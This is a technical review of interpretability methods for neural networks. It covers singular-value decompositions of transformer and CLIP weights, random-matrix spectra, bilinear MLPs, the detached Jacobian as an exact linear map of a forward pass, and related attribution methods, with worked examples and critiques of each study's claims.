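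The strongest direction may be hard to interpret. Its singular value is 3.8 times the second largest in Gemma and 5.9 times in Qwen. Token vectors probably share a large common component, and nobody subtracts their average before taking the SVD, so the first direction would mostly follow that component. It would then rank tokens by how much of the component they have, which may depend more on frequency than on meaning.

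Miyashita proposes the method as a safety check because some directions in Qwen correspond to words too offensive to print, both before and after instruction tuning. However, these directions show only that the model has vectors for such words, not how readily it would produce them.

### Sparse explanations of image directions

A list of the nearest words can also describe a direction badly. If a direction stands for a red apple and the vocabulary has only "red" and "apple", the top match gives only half the meaning. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, tried to solve this for CLIP. CLIP is a pair of networks that map images and captions into a common space, so directions in the image network can be compared with phrases. They decomposed the OV matrices of the last four layers of a CLIP model, with 16 heads per layer and 64 singular pairs per head, and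 focused on the write directions.

The algorithm describes each direction as a weighted sum of a few phrases from a large concept dictionary, using only nonnegative weights. It first picks the phrase closest to the direction and subtracts that phrase's contribution. It then scores each candidate phrase by adding how well it matches what is left of the direction to its average similarity to the phrases already chosen. The algorithm selects the phrase with the highest score, recalculates all the weights, and repeats until it has the desired number of phrases.

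One direction in the last layer came out as a sum of "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and similar phrases. Another, three layers earlier, combined "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which suggests that it represents pairs, a pattern that a search for single words might well have missed.

Gentile and colleagues had a language model rate the coherence of each set of phrases from 1 to 5 and measured fidelity as the cosine between the direction and the weighted sum. Taking the nearest phrases gave coherent sets that reconstructed the directions poorly, even with 50 phrases. Dropping the similarity part of the score gave good reconstructions from unrelated phrases. The full algorithm balanced coherence and fidelity. But its coherence ratings are weak evidence about the directions, because the algorithm chooses phrases partly for their coherence.

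Replacing the last layer's singular vectors with reconstructions built from the phrases hardly changed CLIP's accuracy at classifying images, so the phrases capture most of what matters in these directions for classification. A direction may still mix several features, since a sum of phrases can describe a mixture as well as a single concept.

Gentile and colleagues also searched a collection of 12 million images for the ones most similar to each direction, and used a vision model to check whether these images matched the phrases. Agreement was consistently high, especially in the last layer. This is a better test than coherence because the algorithm did not use the images. Brown had earlier used example images to study the singular directions of convolutional networks, an older type of image model.

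Gentile and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on pictures of flowers, pets or birds. The singular vectors of the OV matrices barely changed. The researchers then decomposed the difference between the new and old weights, and a language model judged most of the resulting directions relevant to the new task. The phrases describing these directions included "alpine flowers" after training on flowers and "english bulldog" after training on pets. This is some of the best evidence that singular directions of weights can reflect what a model has learned, because the training data fixed the expected theme in advance and the analyst couldn't choose one after reading the phrases.

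### Singular pairs as an alternative to trained dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders also produce readable directions, but they need a lot of text and computing time to train. Xue and Andrzejak, in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026), propose the singular pairs of MLP weights as a substitute, and call each pair a detector–effector unit. The detector is a singular vector that responds to a pattern in the input and controls how strongly the unit writes a second vector, the effector. They also measure how much each unit contributes directly to the model's predictions, which goes beyond reading the weights.

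In experiments on the GPT-2 family, the researchers found the most important pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a dictionary. They also stress that their singular pairs are faithful to the original weights, whereas trained dictionaries only approximate the model. Both advantages largely follow from using an SVD, which needs no training and whose terms always add up to the original matrix. The SVD of a random matrix would have the same advantages, so they don't show that a singular pair is a better unit of analysis than a dictionary direction. A dictionary can also contain many more directions than the residual stream has dimensions, while an SVD can't.

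### Learned structure among the weak directions

Most of these studies decode only the strongest directions. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, checked whether training leaves traces elsewhere in the spectrum, which is the full set of a matrix's singular values. They compared trained weights with a result from random matrix theory called the Marchenko–Pastur law. Take a large matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is at most n, and fill it with independent random numbers of mean zero and standard deviation s. Nearly all its singular values then lie between

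s(√n − √m) and s(√n + √m)

A model's weights start out random, so values outside this range after training are a sign of learning.

The range of singular values expected by chance depends on the shape of the matrix. For a random 768 by 768 matrix whose entries have standard deviation s, the range is 0 to about 55s, so small singular values are expected. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, the shape of an MLP matrix in BERT, it is about 28s to 83s. A singular value near zero is then as unusual as a very large one, and suggests that training has weakened the model's response to that direction.

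Staats and colleagues compared the singular values of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama 3.1 8B with the range expected for random matrices. The query, key and value matrices had singular values well above that range. Pythia's MLP matrices and two of the three MLP matrices in Llama had outliers both above and below it. The singular values of the attention-output matrices mostly stayed within the range.

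They then ran text through the models and found the directions along which each layer's inputs vary most. If an outlying singular value reflects learning, its read direction might match one of these. In one of BERT's MLP matrices, the best match had a cosine above 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and a much lower one in the middle. A random direction in 768 dimensions would reach only about 0.12. In Pythia's checkpoints, the matches for the largest singular values began to form within the first 1,000 training steps, but those for the smallest appeared much later.

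A direction with a small singular value can still matter if the inputs have a large component along it. Training may shrink the singular value because that component is large, without making the direction useless. Staats and colleagues found that removing the smallest tenth of the singular values from Pythia's MLP matrices hurt the model's predictions more than removing a tenth from the middle. The 2025 conference version of *Small Singular Values Matter* adds that after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential tenth.

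An analyst who keeps only the top directions can therefore lose structure the model has learned. The GPT-2 counts covered only the top 30 or 40 of roughly a thousand directions per MLP matrix, so we can't infer from them whether the weakest directions decode into words.

Rotating the singular vectors of a random matrix to any other orthogonal directions leaves its singular values unchanged, so an attention-output matrix with a random-looking spectrum may still have meaningful directions. Gentile and colleagues found readable directions in CLIP's OV matrices, which contain the attention-output weights, but Staats and colleagues did not examine CLIP's spectra.

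Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, ignore singular values and measure how much the space that one head writes to overlaps with the space that a later head reads from. For heads with 64 dimensions, the measure runs from 0 to 64, and two random spaces in GPT-2 small would score about 5 on average. The measure doesn't depend on individual directions, so near-equal singular values are not a problem.

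In GPT-2 small, high scores picked out known connections between the heads that identify who receives the gift in sentences like the one about Simon and Andrew. An older score, which gives more weight to directions with large singular values, showed these connections less clearly. Treating strong and weak directions alike may therefore be a better way to find which heads are connected, but it no longer shows what information any one direction carries.

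### What depends on the input

Weights alone don't show how much of each direction real inputs contain. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) ran 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text through Gemma-2-2B and measured how much of each layer's output lay along the singular write directions. In the layers they list, each of the strongest directions of the MLP output weights accounted for only 1.2 to 1.6 percent of the output's squared length on average.

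Manvi and Tajreen also cut the matrix into blocks of 512 columns and decomposed each block separately. In all the listed layers except the last, these directions accounted for 11 to 17 percent each. They conclude that an SVD of the whole matrix is a poor summary of how the matrix is used on real text.

This comparison is misleading. Orthogonal directions can together account for at most 100 percent of the output, so the 36 directions used by default could average at most 2.8 percent each if they were orthogonal. The block directions exceed this limit, so many of them must point nearly the same way and count the same part of the output repeatedly. The 36 directions from the whole matrix, at about 1.5 percent each, would together account for roughly half of the output, which is a lot for a space of 2,304 dimensions.

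Two of the matrix types failed Manvi and Tajreen's tests until they used data. One was the value matrix, whose outputs attention mixes across token positions. The other was the MLP's "up" matrix. Gemma's MLPs are gated, so they multiply each hidden neuron's value by a gate, a second number that also depends on the input. The up matrix's singular directions passed only after Manvi and Tajreen multiplied each row by its average gate on the text. The map the model applies to text differs from the stored matrix, and the gates for a particular input can differ a good deal from their average.

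GPT-2's MLPs have no gates, but their nonlinear function causes a similar problem. Suppose that an MLP has two hidden neurons and that its nonlinear function sets negative values to zero. The input weights have two singular pairs:

- The first reads v₁ with strength 2 and writes equally to both neurons, so the input v₁ gives them the values (1.41, 1.41).
- The second reads v₂ with strength 1 and writes to the neurons with opposite signs, so the input v₂ gives them the values (0.71, −0.71).

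For the input v₂ alone, the function sets the second value to zero and outputs (0.71, 0). For v₁ + v₂, the neurons receive (2.12, 0.71), and the function leaves both values unchanged because they are positive. Adding v₂ to v₁ therefore lowers the second neuron's output by 0.71, even though v₂ alone has no effect on it.

The inputs v₂ and −v₂ also no longer produce opposite outputs. The input −v₂ leaves (0, 0.71), which isn't the negative of what v₂ leaves. If the first neuron promotes words about fire and the second promotes words about ice, then v₂ promotes fire and −v₂ promotes ice. Someone who treated the layer as purely linear would also conclude that each input suppresses the other's words, which is wrong when v₂ or −v₂ is the whole input. Decomposing the two matrices separately can't reveal this, because it depends on which neurons are active.

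### Bilinear MLPs

There is one type of MLP for which the weights do give a complete account. In a gated MLP, hidden neuron k typically has the value f(p_k · x) · (q_k · x), where p_k and q_k are rows of two weight matrices and f is a nonlinear function. A bilinear MLP leaves out f. If d_k is the direction that neuron k writes, the output is

y = Σ_k (p_k · x)(q_k · x) d_k

This is still nonlinear, since doubling x makes the output four times as large. But every term is a product of two linear readings, so the sum can be rearranged. For any direction u in the output, such as the unembedding vector of a token, the amount of u in the output is

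u · y = xᵀQx, where Q = ½ Σ_k (u · d_k)(p_k q_kᵀ + q_k p_kᵀ)

The matrix Q depends only on the weights and the choice of u. It is also symmetric, so it has orthogonal eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … with real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, and

u · y = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

This formula holds exactly for every input. No neuron switches on or off, so the analyst doesn't need to know which are active. Directions with positive eigenvalues increase the amount of u, and those with negative eigenvalues reduce it. The SVD of a symmetric matrix gives the same directions, apart from arbitrary choices when singular values tie, but its singular values don't show the signs of the eigenvalues.

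For example, suppose that a single hidden neuron multiplies x₁ by x₂ and writes the result along u. If both inputs are either 0 or 1, the output is 1 only when both are present. Decomposing the two input matrices separately gives one direction that reads x₁ and another that reads x₂, without any sign that the model multiplies them. The matrix Q has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0), with eigenvalue ½ along (1, 1) and −½ along (1, −1). Written out, this is

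x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The first term rewards inputs that occur together, and the second subtracts the credit when only one of them is present.

The analyst can also use SVD to find u instead of choosing it by hand. The numbers that define all the outputs form one large matrix, with a row for each output dimension and a column for each pair of input dimensions. The SVD of this matrix gives a ranked list of output directions, each matched with a pattern of input pairs. An eigendecomposition then splits each pattern into eigenvectors, as before.

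The eigenvectors of each Q are orthogonal, so they can still blend features that overlap. The formula squares each reading, so v and −v have the same effect, and both ends of a decoded direction may matter. Measuring how much a given text uses each direction still requires running the model on that text. The formula also covers only one MLP at a time, starting from its normalized input. It doesn't apply to GPT-2, Gemma or Llama, because their MLPs have a nonlinear activation function that bilinear MLPs lack.

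## How the detached Jacobian turns one forward pass into a linear map

Unlike in a bilinear MLP, a weight matrix's contribution in GPT-2, Gemma or Llama depends on gates, attention weights and normalization factors that change with the input. If an analyst holds these fixed at their values for one input, only matrix multiplications and additions remain, and these combine into a single linear map for each token. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025), the journal version of the paper that introduced the detached Jacobian, uses this to rewrite a model's whole forward pass, its computation from prompt to prediction.

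### Image denoisers without biases

The idea comes from networks that remove noise from photographs. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, studied networks whose layers multiply by weights, add constants called biases, and then apply a ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero. For a particular image, each neuron is either on or off, so the ReLU multiplies it by 1 or by 0. The network therefore acts on that image as one matrix plus one constant vector:

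f(x) = J(x)·x + b(x)

Here J(x) is the ordinary Jacobian at x, and b(x) is the combined effect of all the biases. Mohan and colleagues found that b(x) was small at the noise levels used in training but grew very rapidly at higher ones, where the networks also denoised badly. When they removed every bias, the output became exactly J(x)·x, and the networks could handle noise levels not used in training.

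The same result follows from scaling. Without biases, doubling the image doubles every value in the network and switches no neuron on or off, so f(αx) = α·f(x) for any positive α. Differentiating both sides with respect to α, at α = 1, gives J(x)·x = f(x). If f(αx) = αᵏ·f(x), the same step gives J(x)·x = k·f(x). The ordinary Jacobian failed for the toy function (2xy, y − x) at (1, 1) because the first output quadruples when the input doubles, so k is 2 for that output and J(x)·x has first entry 4 instead of 2.

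Mohan and colleagues wrote the network as a matrix, which let them see how it denoises. Each row holds the weights the network uses to average noisy pixels into one denoised pixel. The averages spread over uniform areas and stopped at edges. In an SVD of the Jacobian for images of 1,600 pixels, most singular values were close to zero, and the write directions with larger singular values looked like features of the clean image.

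### Freezing the nonlinear parts

A transformer's output doesn't scale in proportion to its input, even if the model has no biases. Normalization, activation functions and attention each break this proportionality, and Golden restores it in each case by treating one factor as a constant.

RMSNorm, the normalization in Llama, divides a vector by the square root of its mean squared entry. If we ignore the tiny constant that models add to avoid dividing by zero, doubling the input leaves the output unchanged, so k is 0 and the ordinary Jacobian times the input is always zero. For the input (3, 4), the mean squared entry is 12.5, whose square root is 3.54, so the output is (0.85, 1.13). The ordinary Jacobian has rows (0.181, −0.136) and (−0.136, 0.102), and multiplying it by (3, 4) gives (0, 0).

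Golden holds the divisor at 3.54, so the function becomes x/3.54 and its Jacobian is 0.28 times the identity matrix. Multiplying this Jacobian by (3, 4) gives (0.85, 1.13), the true output.

Freezing also changes the singular vectors. The ordinary Jacobian has one non-zero singular value, and its read direction is (0.8, −0.6), perpendicular to the input. The detached Jacobian has two equal singular values, so its singular vectors can point anywhere in the plane.

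Activation functions need a similar fix. Swish multiplies its input by a sigmoid, a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the input, so Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x). At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The true slope there is 1.09, because raising the input also raises the sigmoid, and 1.09 times 2 is 2.18, which is more than the actual output. With the sigmoid frozen at 0.88, the slope is also 0.88, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct output of 1.76.

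The two slopes can differ in sign. At an input of −2, the frozen slope is 0.12 but the true slope is −0.09, so a small increase in the input lowers the output even though the frozen slope is positive.

Llama's MLPs are gated, and Golden treats them slightly differently. If W_gate and W_up are the two input matrices, the hidden neurons' values are Swish(W_gate·x) ⊗ (W_up·x), where ⊗ multiplies matching entries. Golden freezes the whole Swish factor and lets only W_up·x vary. Freezing just the sigmoid inside Swish wouldn't be enough, because the values would still contain the product of two linear functions of x, W_gate·x and W_up·x, and the Jacobian times the input would be twice the output.

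In attention, Golden freezes the attention weights A_ij. A head's output at position i, the sum over j of A_ij · W_OV · x_j, is then linear in the x's, and the Jacobian from token j to position i is A_ij · W_OV. For a single head with normalized inputs, the singular vectors of this Jacobian are those of W_OV, and the prompt only scales the singular values. When a layer sums several heads, the singular vectors of the sum do depend on the prompt, because the attention weights determine how much each head contributes.

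The QK matrix affects this map only by helping to set the attention weights A_ij. Suppose one word in a prompt makes a head attend to a name elsewhere, and the head then copies the name. The detached Jacobian attributes the copying to the name, and attributes nothing through that head to the word that directed the attention.

### The Jacobian of an MLP

Consider an MLP without gates or biases. It computes h = W_in · x, applies an activation function f to each entry of h, and multiplies the result by W_out. Its Jacobian is

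J = W_out · D · W_in

where D is a diagonal matrix with one number per hidden neuron. In the ordinary Jacobian, neuron k's number is the slope f′(h_k). In the detached Jacobian, it is the ratio f(h_k)/h_k. If f is Swish and two neurons have the values 2 and −2, the ordinary diagonal is (1.09, −0.09) and the detached one is (0.88, 0.12). For a ReLU, the slope and the ratio are both 1 for a positive value and 0 for a negative one, so Mohan and colleagues didn't need to change their activation functions. They did freeze the variance in their normalization layers, and Golden does much the same for RMSNorm.

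For a gated MLP, the detached Jacobian has the same form:

J⁺ = W_out · diag(Swish(W_gate·x)) · W_up

The ordinary Jacobian has this term and another one, for the effect of the input on the gates:

J = J⁺ + W_out · diag((W_up·x) ⊗ Swish′(W_gate·x)) · W_gate

The detached version discards everything that the MLP reads through W_gate, apart from the numbers on the diagonal.

Decomposing either product, rather than the input and output weights separately, gives singular pairs with both vectors in the residual stream. Each singular pair of W_out · D · W_in therefore connects something the MLP reads to something it writes, and an analyst can decode both. However, D changes with the input. In the earlier example with two ReLU neurons, the input v₂ left only the first neuron on, so the map has rank one. The input v₁ + v₂ left both on, so the map can have rank two with the same weights.

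### From one layer to the whole prompt

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so with everything frozen it is the identity plus a sum of matrix products, and the layers multiply together. If the prompt's token embeddings are x₀ to xₖ, the final vector y from which the model predicts the next token is

y = J⁺₀·x₀ + J⁺₁·x₁ + … + J⁺ₖ·xₖ

Each matrix multiplies the embedding of one token, but it depends on the entire prompt, because every token can affect the frozen numbers. Golden illustrates this with Llama 3.2 3B. Given only the marker that begins every text, the model predicts "The", and the sum has one term. Adding "The" to the prompt gives the sum a second term and changes the matrix for the opening marker. The model goes on to write "The 2019-2020 season", with a new set of matrices for each token it predicts.

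The approach extends the work of Elhage and colleagues, who treated attention weights as fixed in small models without MLPs or normalization. Golden did the same for complete modern models and then computed the matrices explicitly.

PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a function called detach() that returns its input unchanged but makes PyTorch treat it as a constant when calculating derivatives. Golden inserts detach() in the normalization, activation and attention code, then uses PyTorch to compute the Jacobian, which avoids multiplying the layers out by hand. This changes the derivatives but not the model's output. The same method gives a linear map for the model up to any layer, or for the attention or MLP part of a single layer.

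### How exact it is and what it costs

Golden tested the result by multiplying the matrices by the embeddings and comparing the sum with the model's output. In double precision, the length of the error was less than 10⁻¹³ of the length of the output, and typically about 10⁻¹⁴. The ordinary Jacobian gave a result far from the output.

Errors this small look like rounding, and results at lower precision support that. In the first version of the paper, from May 2025, Golden reported relative errors of about 10⁻⁶ for 32-bit numbers and 10⁻³ for 16-bit numbers. If freezing were only a good approximation, some error would remain however precise the arithmetic. The test confirms that the code froze everything it had to and that no bias contributed to the output. It can't show anything about how a model works, because the equality follows from algebra.

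The journal version covers models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, up to Qwen 3 14B. An appendix adds versions of Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2, and a Qwen model that DeepSeek retrained. The largest model in the May version was a compressed Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. All of these models have linear layers without biases. In a model with biases, such as GPT-2, the sum would need an extra constant term, like b(x) in the denoisers.

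For a prompt of eight tokens, the matrices for Llama 3.2 3B together have about 75 million entries. Golden computed them in about 10 seconds in 32-bit precision on a 24 GB GPU. For Qwen 3 14B in double precision, Golden reports 20 seconds on a 40 GB GPU. The weights alone would take more than 110 GB at that precision, so either part of the model was stored elsewhere or one of these figures is wrong.

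Longer prompts need a shortcut such as Lanczos iteration, a standard method for finding a matrix's strongest singular vectors without writing the matrix down. It only requires the matrix's products with a series of chosen vectors, which software can calculate by running derivatives through the model. Golden implemented it for Gemma 3 4B and obtained the top 16 singular vectors per token for prompts of up to 100 tokens. With only the top vector per token, and 80 GB of memory, it worked for more than 400 tokens. However, a few singular vectors don't reproduce the output exactly, and the error depends on how quickly the singular values fall.

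An analyst has to repeat the calculation for every token the model writes, which is far more work than decomposing a weight matrix once.

### A map that holds at one point

The May version of the paper was titled *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*. By October, "Equivalent" had replaced "Locally" in the title, and the text described the models as "pointwise" linear. The new wording is more accurate. A locally linear function behaves like one fixed matrix throughout some region around the input. The bias-free denoisers behave this way as long as no neuron switches on or off, so the same Jacobian reproduces their output and gives the effect of small changes to the input.

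In a transformer, the ordinary Jacobian gives the effect of small changes to the input, and the detached Jacobian gives the output. One matrix generally can't do both. For example, if the input to RMSNorm grows by 1 percent, from (3, 4) to (3.03, 4.04), the output doesn't change. The ordinary Jacobian correctly gives a change of zero, but the detached Jacobian gives a rise of 1 percent.

Golden attributes this limit to strong curvature, which makes the detached Jacobian extremely different a short distance away. That may be true of large models, but the problem doesn't depend on it. In the RMSNorm example, the detached Jacobian goes from 0.283 to 0.280 times the identity, which is hardly any change. What matters is that the output is a product, J⁺(x)·x. A small step dx changes it by

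J⁺(x)·dx + dJ⁺·x

where dJ⁺ is the change in the frozen numbers. The second term is usually about as large as the first, however small the step. Freezing leaves it out.

The detached Jacobian shows only how much a direction in an input embedding adds to the output when all the gates and attention weights stay fixed. Changing the word changes them too, so the Jacobian doesn't show what the model would then predict. But an interpretation usually implies something about changes. Someone who says that a model predicted "most" because of a direction in the embedding of "bridge" will expect a different prediction without that direction. Golden argues that nearby inputs are of little interest because a language model only receives the embeddings of tokens in its vocabulary, never points between them. This is a fair point about small changes to embeddings, but it doesn't apply to replacing one word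 with another.

The same caution applies when the matrices from one prompt multiply the embeddings of another, as Golden does to steer models towards a topic. The exactness test doesn't cover this case.

### Other maps that are just as exact

Reproducing the output is also a much weaker requirement than it seems. For a model with one input vector x and output y, consider the matrix

M = y·xᵀ / |x|²

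The matrix M = y·xᵀ/|x|² maps x to y, because xᵀ·x equals |x|². The model's final output, y, is the only part of M that comes from the model. M has a single singular pair, made up of the input direction and the output direction. Decoding the pair would give the input token for the first and, in most cases, the predicted token for the second. A map can therefore have a low stable rank and decode to sensible tokens at both ends without containing any information about how the model reached its answer.

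The same construction works for a prompt with several tokens. If each token's matrix is y·xᵢᵀ divided by the sum of the squared lengths of all the input vectors, then multiplying each matrix by its xᵢ and adding the results gives y.

There are infinitely many other possibilities, because adding any matrix that sends x to zero makes no difference to the result. For one token in Llama 3.2 3B, the output provides 3,072 equations, and the matrix has 9.4 million unknown entries. Even the ordinary Jacobian qualifies after a small correction. The matrix

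J + (y − J·x)·xᵀ / |x|²

reproduces the output exactly, and it still gives the correct effect of any small change that is perpendicular to the input. For RMSNorm, it happens to equal the detached Jacobian. At (3, 4), the trivial matrix M has rows (0.102, 0.136) and (0.136, 0.181), and adding the ordinary Jacobian gives 0.28 times the identity. For Swish applied to several neurons at once, the two differ.

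Unlike M, the detached Jacobian combines the model's own weight matrices in the order the model applies them, so one can decompose it by layer or by head. This is a reasonable argument for freezing parts of the computation, but it doesn't determine which parts to freeze.

More than one linear map can reproduce the same forward pass, as Llama's gated MLPs show. If a neuron has a gate of 3 and an up value of 5, its output is 15. Golden freezes the gate and obtains 3 times the up value. One could instead freeze the up value and the sigmoid inside the Swish, so that the neuron reads the residual stream through W_gate. One could also split the output equally between the two routes, as 1.5 times the up value plus 2.5 times the gate (7.5 + 7.5), again with the gate's sigmoid frozen. All three maps use the model's weights and return 15, but they read different directions of the residual stream, so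 their singular vectors will generally differ.

### The same choice in attribution methods

Ali, Schnake and colleagues inserted the same detach() calls for attention weights and normalization in *XAI for Transformers* (2022), three years before Golden's paper, which doesn't cite them. They were working on attribution, the task of dividing a prediction among the parts of the input. They started from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a prediction backwards through a network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. Ideally the shares add up to the prediction, a property called conservation.

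A simple way to compute shares is to multiply each input by its gradient. Ali and colleagues proved that at normalization these shares sum to only ε/(ε + v) of the correct total, where v is the variance of the input and ε is the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. When ε is negligible, the shares sum to essentially zero, as in the example at (3, 4). In attention, the sum is off by an amount that depends on the covariance between the attention scores and the inputs. Freezing the normalization factor and the attention scores restores the correct total, except for small errors that Ali and colleagues attribute mainly to biases.

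They did not freeze activation functions, but otherwise their scores are closely related to the detached Jacobian. For a logit with unembedding vector w, the share of token i is

w · (J⁺ᵢ·xᵢ)

Attribution keeps only one number for each token, but an SVD needs the whole matrix, which Golden keeps. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), a paper on forecasting, states the connection more generally by computing LRP as the input times a gradient with modified local Jacobians.

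The tests by Ali and colleagues could have produced evidence against their choice of what to freeze, unlike Golden's exactness check. In one test, they replaced every word of a text with a blank, restored the words in order of relevance, and recorded how quickly the model became confident in the right answer. A good ranking restores that confidence early. On SST-2, a collection of film reviews, random order scored 0.66 and ordinary gradients scored 0.85. Freezing only the attention weights raised the score slightly, to 0.86, while freezing only normalization raised it to 0.91. Freezing both gave the best score on all nine datasets, which included molecules and images of digits.

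This is useful evidence for freezing normalization. The evidence for freezing attention is weaker, since doing that alone lowered the score slightly on another set of film reviews, from 0.920 to 0.911. The trivial matrices would presumably do badly on such a test, because they give each token a share proportional to the squared length of its embedding, regardless of the prediction. But the test only measures how whole tokens are ranked, and two maps could give every token the same share while having quite different singular vectors.

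Later attribution methods differ in how they handle attention. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares two of them. CP-LRP keeps the attention weights fixed, as Golden does, while AttnLRP divides the credit between the attention weights and the vectors they move, so a token can also get credit for directing attention. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that AttnLRP, too, amounts to multiplying the input by a gradient with modified rules for products, normalization and activations, so both methods belong to the same family of maps.

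On image models, *HiLRP* (2026) measured how much of the prediction the shares retained after passing through the whole network. The result was 0.82 with fixed attention weights and only 0.29 with AttnLRP's treatment of attention. Yet AttnLRP was better at locating the relevant part of the picture on ViT-B, a standard image transformer. *HiLRP* still favors fixed weights, partly because AttnLRP's shares no longer break the prediction down into parts. An analyst who wants to know which part of the picture mattered might reasonably choose AttnLRP.

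## Studies of the Jacobian at a single input

Golden decomposed each token's detached Jacobian to find the directions through which a prompt's words contribute to the predicted next word. The main example is the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". Marin is the county at the northern end of San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge. Llama 3.2 3B continues the prompt with "most", Gemma 3 4B with "Golden" and Qwen 3 14B with "only".

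### From the prompt to the next word

In Llama 3.2 3B, Golden found that the strongest read directions decoded to variants of the prompt's own words, such as "bridge", "Marin" and "is", while others decoded to tokens with no clear relation to the prompt. The write directions decoded to words that could come next, including "most" and "first". Unlike in the image denoisers, where each read direction closely resembled its write direction, the two differ substantially in the language models, which makes sense for a map from words to the words that follow them.

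In a forum comment, Golden contrasts the detached Jacobian with the Jacobian lens. The lens identifies the variables that a model represents, while the detached Jacobian captures how the model computes its output from a particular input.

A trivial matrix built from only the input and the output would also decode to the prompt on its input side and the prediction on its output side, so decoded words that appear in neither the prompt nor the prediction are more informative.

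Golden also decoded the largest rows and columns of each matrix and got similar tokens. This isn't independent confirmation, because when one singular pair dominates a matrix, every row is nearly a multiple of that pair's read direction and every column is nearly a multiple of its write direction.

### Layer by layer

The same calculation can stop at any layer. For Qwen 3 14B, Golden lists the top tokens for the three strongest singular vectors of each token's matrix at successive layers. These are presumably write directions, since Golden uses them to track when the predicted word appears. (The May version of the paper has the same lists under the name Qwen 3 8B, so one of the labels is wrong.)

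Golden leaves the early layers out of the main table because their tokens are unintelligible. At layer 20, the lists still include "TRY", "NORMAL" and "akedown". At layer 22, the strongest direction for "out" gives "first", "hardest", "fastest", "exiting" and "ramp", and by layer 25 most of the lists for the first few words have a theme. These are the first three tokens for the strongest direction of each of the prompt's first three words:

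| Layer | "The" | "bridge" | "out" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | largest, most, first | bridge, bridges, Bridge | hardest, ones, exit |
| 28 | bridge, longest, largest | bridge, bridges, Bridge | highway, exit, bottleneck |
| 33 | only, first, last | bridge, Bridge, bridges | only, last, first |

The lists for "out" include "highway" and "exit", which are in neither the prompt nor the prediction but suit a sentence about the way out of a place. By layer 33, "only" tops the lists for both "The" and "out". The matrix for "bridge" still mainly writes "bridge", which isn't a likely next word, so Golden's summary of the write directions as candidate next words fits some tokens better than others.

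The weaker directions are harder to interpret. The second direction for "out" at layer 33 gives "span", "public", "member", "library", "platform", "floating", "intervening" and "deck". Golden picks out "span", "deck", "platform" and "floating" as architectural terms, but "public", "member", "library" and "platform" could just as well be programming terms. The third direction gives "Kuwait", "Nile", "Edmonton", "Saskatchewan" and "Tulsa", which Golden describes as places with notable bridges. At layer 29, the third direction for the same word gave "Saddam", "Mosul", "Elvis", "metaphor" and "incident". A reader without the prompt probably wouldn't guess from these lists that it was about a bridge, which would be easy to test. In Gemma 3 4B, one list at layer 29 still includes fragments such as "wachung" and "azitt".

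Golden compares the appearance of readable tokens to a phase change. The change may partly be an artifact of the decoding, because decoding through the unembedding works poorly in early layers.

Results from Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, are similar. Golden projected the top two singular vectors of each layer's output onto those of the last layer. The projections stayed near zero for the first 10 layers and began to move towards the final directions at layer 11. This was well before the vectors could be read as words, since "only", a plausible next word, didn't appear in the decoded tokens until layer 19.

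### What the low rank means

Golden then measured stable ranks over 100 short phrases, such as "To see" and "The broken". The average for the first token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. These figures aren't quite comparable, because Llama's first token is the marker that opens every text, while Qwen's is the first word of the phrase. For later tokens, the stable rank was higher in Qwen than in Llama.

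Golden concludes that a few singular vectors are enough to approximate the whole forward pass. That may be true, but a stable rank of 1.01 also allows a hundred other directions, each a hundredth as strong as the first. Those weak directions could still matter because the output is a sum over tokens, and the strong parts can cancel. For example, if one token contributes (10, 1) and another contributes (−9.9, 0), the sum is (0.1, 1), which comes almost entirely from the weak direction. To test the conclusion directly, one could keep only the strongest few singular vector pairs for each token, rebuild the output, and check whether the model still predicts the same word.

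The forum comment goes further, claiming that the method gives the exact dimensionality of the representation because the map has no higher-order terms. But equally exact maps can have different ranks, so the stable rank depends on the chosen map and may not measure how many dimensions the model uses.

A single very large activation could also produce a low stable rank. In a gated MLP, the detached Jacobian weights each neuron by its gate. Suppose 101 neurons have orthogonal read directions and orthogonal write directions, and one gate is 100 while the others are 1. The MLP's stable rank is then 1.01, although all 101 neurons are active.

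Many language models have a few extremely large activations, often at the first token, which might explain why the first token's stable rank is so low. Golden also found that the first token had the largest singular values in every model examined, and attributed this to positional information becoming entangled with meaning. Neither observation establishes why the stable rank is low. If large activations are the cause, removing the few neurons with the largest gates and recomputing the matrix should raise its stable rank.

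Depth can have the same effect, because the layers' Jacobians multiply together. Suppose that each of 28 layers stretches the same direction by a factor of 1.2 and leaves the other 3,071 unchanged. Each layer's Jacobian has a stable rank of about 2,100, but their product stretches that direction by a factor of 165 and has a stable rank of only 1.11.

Golden's results for Llama 3.2 3B are consistent with this. The stable rank of the map from the embeddings to layer k falls steadily as k increases. The stable rank of the maps to the attention and MLP outputs also falls, apart from a slight rise at layer 3. But the stable rank of the maps for individual layers has a large peak near the end of the model. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so its map includes the identity matrix, and a layer that did nothing would have the highest possible stable rank. The peak therefore doesn't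 necessarily mean that those layers do more.

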